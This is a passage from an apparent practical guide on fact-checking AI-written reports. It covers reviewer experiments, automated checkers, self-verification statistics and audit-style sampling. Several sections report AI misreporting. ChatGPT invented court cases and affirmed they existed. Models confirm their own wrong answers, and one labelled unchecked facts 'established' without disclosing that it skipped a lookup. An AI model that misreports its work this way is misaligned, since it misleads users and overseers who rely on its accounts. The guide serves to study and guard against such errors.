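| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Errors caught in an hour | 17 | 26 | 17 |
| Errors accepted in an hour | 6 | 6 | 25 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, which hides a large difference in the errors they caught. People with the explanation accepted nearly everything. That was the right decision for the 70% of answers that were right, but they missed more than half of the wrong ones. In an hour they would catch about as many errors as people reading the full article, and let through four times as many. (The hourly figures are rough, partly because the researchers timed only correct judgements.)

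The passages worked well because they saved people the search but left the decision to them. They also made people somewhat too suspicious, presumably because people took a paragraph that didn't settle the matter as a reason to reject the answer. An overly suspicious reviewer spends a few extra minutes checking, which is much better than publishing an error.

The explanations may have been worse than necessary. The model was prompted to justify the answer whether or not it was correct, while participants read that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. An explanation that covered both sides might do less harm. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the result, and a professional checker might be harder to persuade.

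Passages are enough when one sentence could settle the claim. For short answers such as a location or a technology, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, including main findings and recommended actions, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

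A reviewer should open the whole source when the claim sums up a document, gives a cause or contains a word like "only" or "first". A few retrieved passages can't show, for example, that a report mentions no other cause. She also needs the whole source when the passages don't address the claim, because a tool that searches with the words of a wrong claim may miss the paragraph that corrects it. And she should search the source for a few words from each passage to confirm that it is copied text.

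### Automated checkers that search

Some programs search for evidence and reach a verdict themselves. Huang and colleagues tested several on claims from reports by deep research agents. Early programs split a sentence into small facts and compare each one with snippets from search results. Others are general research agents adapted to the task.

Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, first reads the whole report to understand the claim. It then plans several searches, summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. If the evidence is still thin, it searches again before giving a verdict with its reasons. Every checker in the table uses the same model, GPT-4.1. The last column is an estimate, based on the other published figures, of the false acceptance rate, which here means the share of unsupported claims that a checker passes.

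| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it recognised | Cost per claim | Unsupported claims it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best snippet checker (Fire) | 58.5% | 58.3% | Negligible | About 40% |
| General research agent (GPT-Researcher) | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 | About 75% |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 | About 25% |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 | Just over 40% |

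The four snippet checkers recognised between 37% and 58% of the supported claims. Huang and colleagues explain that the checkers often answered "unsupported" when a search failed, which confuses "not found" with "false". The general agent made the opposite error, accepting sources that were merely on the same subject. Checking ten claims together costs less than a fifth as much and loses only seven points of accuracy, but nearly all of that loss comes from accepting unsupported claims.

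With GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose to 87.2%, and current models would probably do better. This score should be read with caution because experts had revised the test's answers partly by reviewing DeepFact-Eval's own verdicts, so the answers were not fully independent of the program being scored.

The unaided experts correctly judged only 60.8% of the claims whose answers the researchers already knew. These claims were hidden among the others, and most contained a planted error, so rejecting all of them would have scored around 80%. The experts did this badly even though they were doctoral students checking reports on their own research questions, and each had chosen the reports they felt most confident about.

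The experts then reviewed verdicts and evidence from three successively stronger checkers, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. A correct checker corrected a mistaken expert on 22.4% of the claims, while a mistaken checker misled a correct expert on only 2.8%. Both were wrong on another 11.2%, and no expert found the right answer by reviewing a wrong one. The experts also had several chances to think about the same claims, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the checkers.

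This seems to conflict with the experiment by Irons and colleagues, where a model's explanation made people worse at catching errors, but those people had only an explanation written to justify the answer. The experts knew the subject, could look at the literature themselves, and had been told that the checkers made mistakes. They had also recorded their own verdicts before seeing the checker's. A reviewer who uses an automated checker should do the same, at least for important claims.

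In a forty-claim report with eight wrong claims, the one-at-a-time version of the checker would reject about ten claims, six of them actually wrong, and accept about two wrong ones, for around $46. That is worth paying for claims so far down the list that nobody would otherwise check them, but the checker isn't good enough to replace a person for a drug dose, an accusation or anything that a court requires a person to verify.

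In between, the checker can do the searching and the reviewer can do the judging. If the checker marks a claim as supported, she opens the page it used and reads the passage, which takes a minute or two. If it gives no page, its verdict is only another model's opinion. She should apply the tests for independence to whatever it found, because it can find News-USA Today or an invented reference just as she can. It will also miss evidence that nobody has put online, such as a county's paper records or the memory of the person quoted.

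## Why the same model's confirmation is weak evidence

Asking a model whether its own claim is right is faster than checking the claim against a source. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for legal research in the lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca* and asked it whether its answers were right. ChatGPT had invented several court decisions, and a colleague of Schwartz's signed and filed a document citing them in March 2023. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) reports that when Schwartz asked about one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, ChatGPT replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases.

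Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked ChatGPT, whose answer would have been worthless as evidence on either date. His first statement suggested that he asked before relying on the cases and that ChatGPT misled him. In his second, he said he asked only after the court ordered his colleague to explain why it should not sanction him, when Schwartz already suspected that the case was invented. Judge Castel treated the change of story as a sign of bad faith and sanctioned both lawyers and their firm.

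Schwartz also had better evidence. He and the opposing lawyers had both searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided the case later confirmed that the decision was not authentic, and the volume and page in the citation belonged to a different case. These checks would have had different results for a real case, whereas ChatGPT would presumably have called a real case real too. Getting more material from ChatGPT didn't help. When the judge ordered copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and the *Varghese* excerpt cited further decisions that did not exist.

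### How much a yes is worth

Self-confirmation means asking the model that wrote a claim whether the claim is right, and counting its yes as evidence. The yes counts only so far as the model says yes more often to right claims than to wrong ones. To calculate its value, a reviewer can express the chance that the claim is right as odds (a 70% chance is 70 to 30, or 2.33) and multiply by this ratio:

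likelihood ratio = share of right claims that get a yes / share of wrong claims that get a yes

A model that says yes to everything has a ratio of 1, so its yes leaves the odds where they were.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. Each model answered a question, then judged its own answer in a new conversation with the same image. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers (the false acceptance rate), on average across five sets of questions.

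That figure limits how much a yes can support an answer. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and later says yes to all 70. It also says yes to 71% of the 30 wrong ones, or about 21. Of its 91 yeses, 70 are for right answers, so a yes raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to only about 77%. The six models did worse. Their published averages imply that they accepted about 84% of their right answers, so a yes would raise the chance from 70% to about 73%.

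By the same arithmetic, if a checker accepts every right answer, it must accept no more than about 12% of the wrong ones for its yes to raise the probability that an answer is right from 70% to at least 95%.

### Why a model accepts its own mistakes

Jin and colleagues found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. They had six models judge wrong answers from all six, without labels showing which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each model was in general and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the model had written it. For example, a model that accepts half of the comparable errors by other models would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of that range and 90% at the high end.

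Even when the models answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. A model that misreads a scan once will often misread it again, because it has the same image and the same abilities both times. Similarly, a model that has learned the wrong opening year for a bridge will often repeat it in a new conversation.

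More rounds of checking didn't help either. Over five rounds of answering, judging and revising, the models' average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. In each of the five collections, they corrected fewer than 6% of the answers that were wrong at the start.

### Evidence from text and from larger models

The 71.0% does not apply directly to ordinary reports. The models were small, and medical images seem especially hard for them to check. The five models compared had false acceptance rates 22 to 34 percentage points lower on samples of general images than on medical images.

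Text can produce a similar result, though. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, 7,227 trivia questions, and it got 75.5% right. They then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.44, so a confirmation would again raise a 70% chance that an answer is right to about 77%.

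Its "no" was much more informative, because it said no to 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones. If these rates held for a forty-claim report with eight wrong claims, the average result would be:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model says no** | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| **Model says yes** | 5.4 | 31.4 | 36.8 |
| **Total** | 8 | 32 | 40 |

As a flag for errors, the model's "no" has excellent precision (80%) but a recall of only 32%, so about two thirds of the errors would be among the claims the model had confirmed.

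Gemma also accepted its own wrong answers more often than plausible wrong answers it had not written. It accepted about 31% of the latter, judging by the published detection scores. Part of the gap may arise because a model's own errors tend to be on questions it finds hard.

A yes also adds little to the confidence rating the reviewer already has. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's stated confidence helped to predict its later yes or no, even among its wrong answers. A simple classifier could predict the verdict almost perfectly from the network's activity just after the answer, so the verdict was largely fixed before Gemma processed the request to verify. A reviewer who lowers a claim's risk once for a high rating and again for a yes counts much of the same evidence twice.

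How well self-checking works depends on the material. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking helped several models rank their answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but gave unstable results on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The paper suggests, but does not claim to prove, that a model may detect fragile reasoning more easily than a fluent false statement.

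Larger models can be much better checkers, at least in mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), human experts graded 1,860 steps in solutions to recent competition problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written the solutions, and each model then graded its own steps and those of the other two. A step that built on an earlier mistake counted as wrong.

This table compares the checkers discussed so far. The mathematics figures are estimates from the published scores, on the assumption that most of the models' mistakes were accepting wrong steps, as Pandit and colleagues report for weaker checkers.

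| Checker and material | Right items accepted | Wrong items accepted | Likelihood ratio | A yes raises 70% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small models, medical images | 84% | 71% | 1.2 | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 98% | 68% | 1.4 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, competition mathematics | 97% | 56% | 1.7 | 80% |
| GPT-5, competition mathematics | 94% | 21% | 4.4 | 91% |

GPT-5's confirmation is some evidence that a step is correct, though about one confirmed step in eleven would still be wrong. Today's leading models would probably do better. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a model can test a step by working through what is on the page. It can't work out when a bridge opened that way, so these figures probably overstate how reliably a model checks facts from memory.

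### New evidence against another question

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment that separated the effect of new evidence from the effect of merely continuing the conversation. The open model Qwen3-32B saw a table of five candidates and had to decide whether exactly one qualified under a rule. One field that could change the answer was missing. The instructions said that missing meant unknown, and the model could look up the field with a single request. In 33 of 512 attempts, it named a candidate as "established" without looking it up.

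Bronder went back to the point where the model had made each of these claims and continued the conversation in three ways, each with a different reply. The replies were identical except for a one-character code for what the lookup had found.

| Content of the reply | Result |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the claim | The model withdrew 33 of 33 claims |
| Evidence for the claim | The model kept 33 of 33 claims |
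| No information about the field | The model changed 0 of 33 claims |

The meanings of the codes varied between tasks, so the model can't simply have been withdrawing its claim whenever it saw a particular letter.

Like the empty reply in the experiment, a reviewer's "Are you sure?" continues the conversation without adding any information about the claim. The comparison is loose, because the empty reply came from a lookup tool, not a person. A person's doubts may even push a model to abandon a right answer, since models tend to agree with users who are wrong, as Liu and colleagues point out. The experiment also tested repair in only one model, on artificial tables where a single fact settled the matter. A second model, Gemma 4, couldn't be used to test repair because it looked up the field in all 512 of its attempts and never made the error.

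Asking again can sometimes help. In the trivia test, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 for a second answer after each verdict, with no new information, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. But when it changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right only about 28% to 40% of the time. If a model replaces a date it gave earlier, the first date is suspect, but the new one needs checking too.

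### The best case for checking with the same model

A model can find many of its own errors if it has something new to work with. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, had Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 attempt each of about 1,300 office tasks ten times, such as writing a memo from a folder of files. The same model then checked the ten versions, using the original files and tools for searching and calculating. It worked in three separate conversations:

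1. One looked at points on which the versions differed and searched the files for evidence to settle them.
2. Another looked at points on which all the versions agreed and searched for evidence against them.
3. A fresh conversation weighed both sets of findings, chose the best version and corrected it.

In the paper's example, three versions report a company's revenue for 2025. Two give 100 million from a draft report, the third gives 120 million from the final report, and all three give the currency as dollars. The first conversation shows that the final report replaced the draft, and the second shows that the amounts are in euros. A majority vote among the three versions would have kept both the outdated figure and the wrong currency.

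| Average score on five sets of tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Attempt most consistent with the others | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Best of ten, judged by reading them | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Best of ten, checked against the files and corrected | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Just reading ten versions and choosing one gained at most one point. Checking against the files gave a little over half of the full improvement. The rest came from the separate conversations and a written list of faults to look for, such as a growth rate that does not cover the years in its label.

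Zhang and colleagues explain that the checker has the same abilities as the writer but does a different task. It can compare conflicting answers from separate attempts, concentrate on one narrow question, and search the files for a particular fact. A model gets none of this help when someone asks whether its answer is right.

Narrower questions helped with the medical images too. Jin and colleagues had each model produce a rival answer and name one visible detail that would distinguish it from the original. The model then described that detail in a new conversation without seeing either answer, which determined whether the original answer was accepted. The average false acceptance rate fell to 39.5%. But the method also rejected more right answers, so acceptance would still raise a 70% chance that an answer is right to only about 79%. Training is another option. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes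 Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training made even small models much more accurate at checking their own solutions.

VeriHarness is weakest against errors that every attempt shares. On tasks from banking, law and consulting, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same answer in all ten attempts on 917 of 1,692 points, and 34% of those unanimous answers were wrong. (An omission counts as an answer, so some of these may be points that all ten attempts left out.) The version chosen with VeriHarness scored 6.1 points above the average attempt where the attempts disagreed, but only 0.6 points above it where they agreed.

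In the second conversation, the model never rejected a claim that all ten versions had right, so searching for contrary evidence did little harm. But the model missed many shared errors. In about 70% of the misses examined, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result, and the error was in a later step. When the researchers let the model improve its own checking instructions by studying its failures, it added a rule against treating a matching recalculation as confirmation. Human reviewers could adopt the same rule.

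The method is also expensive. The team spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so ten attempts at one task cost around $40 before any checking. That may be reasonable for an important report, but not for looking up a simple fact such as the date a bridge opened.

### Whether a different model solves the problem

A second model's clear advantage is that it doesn't favour the first model's errors as its own, but it can introduce new errors. In *Who Should Verify?*, a working paper from November 2026, Bui and Mai had models review one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 got 786 of 1,000 questions right. Two other models then read its answers and reasons and gave their own answers.

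| Reviewer | Score without seeing the draft | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

Both reviewers had the same score when they worked alone, yet one improved the answers and the other made them worse. A model's test score is therefore a poor guide to how well it reviews. When Bui and Mai repeated the exercise with answers from three other models, no reviewer improved the answers of one model, and the best reviewer for another added only four right answers in 1,000.

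A person who used these reviews only to decide where to look would have done better. Haiku 4.5 changed 220 answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, and 98 of those answers (45%) had been wrong originally. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 93 out of 159 (58%). An answer picked at random had a 21% chance of being wrong. (Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise both percentages.) So even Haiku 4.5, which lowered accuracy overall, was useful for choosing which answers to check, although each reviewer left more than half of the 214 errors uncorrected.

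Errors that both checkers share are harder to notice. Bui and Mai also examined 48 reports on electricity demand forecasts in Singapore, in which a model had run a calculation and then quoted a figure. They compared keeping the quoted figure with copying the latest result of the calculation. The two figures differed in five reports, and both were wrong each time, so the two procedures were equally accurate.

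If the researchers had stopped there, they would have known that neither procedure was better, but not how inaccurate both were. They recalculated all 48 figures from the original measurements and found that the two procedures had given the same wrong figure in 35 of the 43 reports where they agreed. Each was right on only eight reports. Both figures came from one model's work, so if it chose the wrong statistic, the mistake could easily appear in both. Two models that had learned the same falsehood could also agree on a wrong answer.

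Adding more models can add little independent evidence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with those of 100 people per item. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so the panel carried only about as much information as two independent judges and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Under a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2.

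Agreement between models is fairly good evidence that a publication exists, but weaker evidence on a popular misconception or a calculation where people often make one particular mistake. A second model is most useful when it searches for evidence and shows the page it used, because the reviewer can then judge the page herself.

### Asking a model to admit its faults

Developers have also tried to make models more candid through confession training, which OpenAI described in December 2025. The model answers a request and then writes a separate confession of where it fell short. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't lower the answer's score. A version of GPT-5 often admitted faults that its main answer had concealed, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest. Confessions may alert a reviewer to shortcuts, such as leaving a file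 unopened. They help much less with a false date that the model has learned as true, because an honest confession wouldn't list it as a fault.

A model may also fail to mention poor work. In Bronder's experiment, all 33 unsupported answers had the label "established" and no warning that the model had skipped the lookup. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the missing field was unknown, then treated it as a no. If a product records the model's searches and the files it opened, a reviewer should compare that record with the model's account of its work.

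### Using a self-check

A quick self-check can still be worthwhile if the reviewer uses its results only to move claims up her list. If the check returns a no or a contradiction, she should set the chance of error to at least 0.5, as she would after a failed citation. If it returns a yes, she should leave the chance of error unchanged. She should check any proposed correction before changing the text.

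The check works best in a new conversation, with an open question. "In what year did the Aldmoor Bridge open?" gives the model a chance to contradict the draft, whereas "Did it open in 1931?" invites a yes. If the reviewer already has a source, she can give the model the relevant pages and ask it to find the passage:

> Below are a claim and some pages from a source. Quote the sentence that most directly supports or contradicts the claim. If there is no such sentence, answer "not found". Do not use anything you remember about the subject.

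She can then look up the quoted sentence in the source and judge it herself. The model has saved her some searching, and she no longer needs to rely on its assessment of the claim.

Before giving a yes more weight, a reviewer should measure how informative it is by asking the model, in the same way, about claims that people have already checked. If the model answers yes to 38 of 40 right claims and 6 of 10 wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.60, or about 1.6. A yes would then raise a 70% chance that a claim is right to 79%. This ratio is rough because it relies on only ten wrong claims, and it applies only to that model, question and kind of text.

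The review record should keep the model's verdict separate from the result of a check against a source. If the model's output marks the bridge's opening date as wrong, the reviewer adds a task to find the date in a source from the time. If the output confirms the date, the entry still reads "not checked".

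## How much checking is enough

Suppose a reviewer has checked ten claims in a forty-claim report and found nothing wrong. How confident she can be in the other thirty depends on how she chose the ten, how long the report is and how many errors such reports usually contain.

### When every checked claim passes

Bańka and Chudziak work out the simplest case in *More Claims, Less Evidence*. A reviewer checks b of a text's n claims, chosen at random. The text has either no wrong claims or f wrong ones. The reviewer never misjudges a claim, and she passes the text if every claim she checks is right.

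A sound text always passes. An unsound text passes only if all b checks happen to land on right claims. There are C(n, b) ways to choose b claims out of n, and C(n − f, b) ways to choose them from the right ones alone, so the chance of missing every error is:

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

Let p be the chance, before any checking, that the text is sound. Of all texts, a share p are sound and pass, and a share (1 − p)q are unsound and pass anyway. The chance that a text is sound, given that it passed, is therefore:

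p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With 40 claims, two of them wrong, and five checks, the chance q that every check comes back clean is 501,942 / 658,008, or about 0.76. If half of such texts are sound to begin with, five clean checks raise the reviewer's confidence in the report from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.76), or about 57%.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on sets of claims from FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections in which each claim is labeled by whether the evidence supports it. They simulated thousands of random checks. On FEVEROUS, with five checks per set and two wrong claims in each unsound set, 22% of the unsound sets passed when a set had 10 claims, and 88% passed when it had 80. The chance that a passing set was sound fell from 82% to 53%, while the share of all sets that passed rose from 61% to 94%. FEVER gave almost the same figures. When a fifth of the claims in unsound sets were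 wrong at every length, the chance that a passing set was sound fell only from 82% to 76%, so the problem mainly affects long texts with a few scattered errors. The simulation used known labels and perfect checks, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure how well real reviewers check real reports.

The formula also gives the number of checks needed to reach a chosen confidence level. The figures for 10 and 80 claims come from the paper, and the other two rows are calculated with the same formula. All rows assume two errors and p = 0.5.

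| Claims in the text | Checks for 80% confidence | Checks for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 40 | 53 |

An office rule such as "check ten claims per document" is adequate for a short text but close to useless for a long one.

### Realistic values for p and f

Half of all texts being sound may seem pessimistic for current models, but it isn't far off. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI systems write 1,440 memos about company results, working only from official documents. A program then compared 77,272 claims with the same documents. The documents contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the system, yet between 37% and 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. (People who reviewed 200 of these contradictions confirmed 94% of them.)

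About 60% of the memos had no contradicted claims, and the rest had between 1.4 and 3.0 on average. If a 50-claim memo has either no errors or two, checking ten random claims and finding no errors would raise the chance that it is sound from 60% to 70%. If it has either no errors or one, the chance would rise only to 65%. These memos are a favourable case in one respect, because the systems had access to the sources. The count also excludes claims that the documents neither supported nor contradicted, and it gives a trivial slip the same weight as a false profit figure.

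The errors were also clustered. If each claim had been wrong independently, about 68% of the memos from the system called Codex would have contained at least one error, given its error rate. Only 37% did, but those memos had about three errors each. A reviewer who finds one error therefore has reason to expect others in the same memo.

### Checking flagged claims instead of random ones

The paper doesn't cover reviewers who check flagged claims first instead of choosing at random, but a simple extension does. Suppose the language model flags ten of forty claims, two of the forty are wrong, and the reviewer has time for ten checks. If the model flags each error independently with probability r (its flag recall), checking the ten flagged claims misses both errors with probability (1 − r)². Checking ten claims at random misses both with probability (30 × 29) / (40 × 39), or 0.56.

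The table also shows what happens if she checks seven flagged claims and three unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group.

| Flag recall | Misses both: ten flagged | Misses both: seven flagged, three unflagged | Misses both: ten at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Checking flagged claims beats checking random ones only if recall, the share of errors that get flagged, is higher than the share of all claims that get flagged, here 25%. At 10% recall, flags are worse than random checking because they direct the reviewer away from the errors. Finding no errors in ten flagged claims raises the chance that the text is sound from 50% to 86% if recall is 60%, but only to 55% if recall is 10%, and the reviewer's notes look the same in both cases.

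A model's stated uncertainty may do little to help reviewers find errors. In an appendix, Park and colleagues report that reviewing the 20% of answers with the lowest self-confidence left 79.3% of the wrong answers unreviewed, against 80.0% for a random 20%. The errors in that test were planted, so it is a poor guide to how well a model rates claims it wrote itself. But confidence ratings also did little better than chance on law questions.

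The calculation makes several assumptions that may fail:

- The model flags exactly ten claims, even in a sound text.
- It catches or misses each error independently. If both errors come from one false belief, it may well flag both or neither, and at a recall of 0.60 the chance of missing both rises from 0.16 to 0.40.
- The list contains every claim in the text.
- The reviewer recognises every error she checks.

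The last assumption is certainly too generous. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had the full article caught about 74% of wrong answers. If a reviewer catches errors at that rate, finding none in 20 random checks of the forty-claim text gives 72% confidence instead of 80%. Even checking all forty claims gives only about 94%.

The table shows that when the flags are good, moving three checks to unflagged claims raises the chance of missing both errors from 0.16 to 0.28. When the flags are bad, it helps a little. The stronger reason to check some unflagged claims is that a reviewer can't otherwise tell whether the flags are good. Three checks in ten is a sensible share for a new model or a new kind of text, and she can reduce it once she has good evidence that the flags work.

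### What a random sample can prove

If no claim in a random sample is wrong, the true error rate could still be above zero. When a share e of the unflagged claims is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives the 95% upper bound, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the result. This bound is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

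Thirty clean checks therefore give an upper bound of about 10%, which is useful over many texts but modest for a single report. When the sample is a large part of the whole, the bound is tighter and has to be calculated by counting combinations. For example, 30 clean checks out of 60 unflagged claims leave at most four errors at the same level of confidence, but five clean checks out of 30 could leave as many as twelve.

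*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a split check of a language model's decisions about data from clinical trial plans. Experts confirmed 35 of the 40 decisions with the lowest confidence and all 24 drawn at random from the rest. The paper concludes that the accuracy is comparable to having two people do all the work by hand. The split was well designed, but the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because 24 clean checks can't rule out an error rate of nearly 12% among the higher-confidence decisions.

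Sampling unflagged claims also lets a reviewer estimate flag recall. Suppose she checks all 100 flagged claims in ten reports like the forty-claim one and finds 50 wrong. She also checks a random 60 of the 300 unflagged claims and finds six wrong. That 10% error rate suggests about 30 errors among all 300, so flag recall is 50 / (50 + 30), or about 63%. With only six errors in the sample, the true figure could be from about 45% to 82%.

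Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for the ones relevant to a case. They call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion" (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021, *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*). Precise estimates need large samples when relevant documents are rare. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample may need to contain about 385 relevant documents, which means 38,500 documents in total if 1% are relevant. No reviewer of reports will check a sample close to that size, so she should treat her estimate of flag recall as rough and keep updating it as she checks more.

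A fact-checker can learn more from a small sample by checking more claims where errors are likelier, then correcting for the uneven sampling. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) used one model to answer questions about heart disease and a cheaper one to compare each claim with the official guidelines. The first model then rechecked 300 claims that the cheaper one had accepted, and disputed 11. A doctor reviewed all 11 and a random 89 of the others, without seeing either model's verdict, and found errors in three of the 11 and two of the 89.

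Adding these up would give an error rate of 5%, which is too high because the disputed claims are over-represented. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives (289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11), or 3.2%. At that rate, the 14,274 accepted claims would contain about 452 errors, in addition to the 284 the checker flagged. On these figures, the checker flagged only about 39% of all errors, with a wide range of 23% to 75%.

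The reviewer should decide what counts as an error before she starts checking a sample, because her standard can greatly change the result. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of medical notes written by AI, a lenient reviewer agreed with 88.5% of the complaints that text was under the wrong heading. A panel told to reject any complaint about text that was at all defensible agreed with 4.3%.

A reviewer should fix the sample size in advance. If a tenth of the unflagged claims are wrong, a sample of ten will contain no errors about 35% of the time. A reviewer who draws a new sample whenever one contains an error, up to three in all, will get an error-free sample about 72% of the time. Lewis and colleagues prove that a similar bias affects legal searches, where teams commonly estimate after every batch what share of the relevant documents they have found, and stop the first time the estimate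 reaches the target. On average, the true share is then below the target.

### When a check finds an error

Correcting an error is relatively easy, but the correction also needs checking. Masimov and colleagues had a model rewrite the claims that the checker had flagged. The rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 real errors in the final answers, many of them by changing correct claims that the checker had wrongly flagged.

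The reviewer should next ask what caused the error and where else the same cause could have operated. AUASB, the Australian body that sets auditing standards, requires auditors to investigate the cause of every error in a sample. They may treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances" and after extra work to show that the rest is unaffected. In the investment memos, about a third of Codex's errors (132 of 402) were false statements that a company had not disclosed a figure. One memo on Home Depot made the same false statement about comparable sales in three sections. A reviewer who found one of these could find the others in minutes by searching for "not disclosed".

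An error in a random sample is also evidence of errors among the claims that weren't sampled. If a reviewer samples five of 30 claims and finds one wrong, the best single estimate is six errors in total, five of them still in the text. This projection works only for the random sample. Errors among flagged claims are weak evidence about the unflagged ones, because the reviewer chose the flagged claims for being doubtful.

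Auditors have to project errors in the same way, under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling. If the result is worse than they had assumed, they must reconsider the rest of their plan. A reviewer can adopt a simple version of this, as long as she decides on it beforehand:

| Result of the random sample | Next step |
|---|---|
| No errors | Stop, if the upper bound is acceptable for this text |
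| One minor error | Correct it, check every claim with the same source or cause, and draw one more sample of the same size |
| One serious error, or two of any kind | Check every claim in the text, or reject it |
| A claim that she can't settle | Count it as an error |

The last row follows AUASB. Under the American standard, which is slightly more lenient, an auditor need not pursue such an item if counting it as an error would not change the conclusion. With a sample of five claims, counting one as an error would nearly always change the conclusion.

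If the sample shows that the flags miss many errors, improving the flags may take less work than checking more claims. In the cardiology test, a single run of the checker caught 36% to 41% of the known errors, and pooling the flags from three runs caught 71% to 80%. The true rates are lower because the known errors included only those that at least one run had flagged, but the gain from pooling is still large.

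### Checking everything, cutting and rejecting

Whether partial checking is acceptable depends on how much harm an error would do. Bańka and Chudziak show that if publishing a sound text is worth V and publishing an unsound one loses L, publishing makes sense only if the chance that the text is sound is at least L / (V + L). If the loss is four times the value, the threshold is 80%. If it is nineteen times the value, the threshold is 95%, and a reviewer with the forty-claim report would have to check 31 claims at random. At five minutes each, the remaining nine would take only another 45 minutes, so she might as well check them all.

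She should also check everything when a rule requires it or when the text is short. Checking the thirteen claims about the Aldmoor Bridge would take about an hour. Auditors likewise examine every item they consider too important to sample, and sample only the rest. GAO's *Report Content* describes a full check, called referencing, for reports by American government auditors. An experienced auditor from outside the project checks the facts, figures and dates, and then whether the conclusions follow.

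Full checks also find errors in careful work. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a check of all fifteen sourced claims in the first draft of its own criteria, which someone who had read the sources wrote without time pressure. Five claims failed, one because a source contradicted it and four because they were broader than the evidence. A random check of three claims would have had a 26% chance of finding no errors.

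When a reviewer has time for only a few checks, shortening the text is often the best use of that time. Suppose she cuts the forty-claim report to its twenty most important claims. If both errors are still in it, ten random checks miss them with probability 0.24 instead of 0.56, and a clean result gives 81% confidence instead of 64%. Cutting also removes any error in the other twenty claims. But she has to cut claims, not just words. The four systems that wrote investment memos all had the same word limit, yet their averages ranged from 48 to 63 claims per memo. It is therefore better to ask for "at most twenty factual claims" than for one page.

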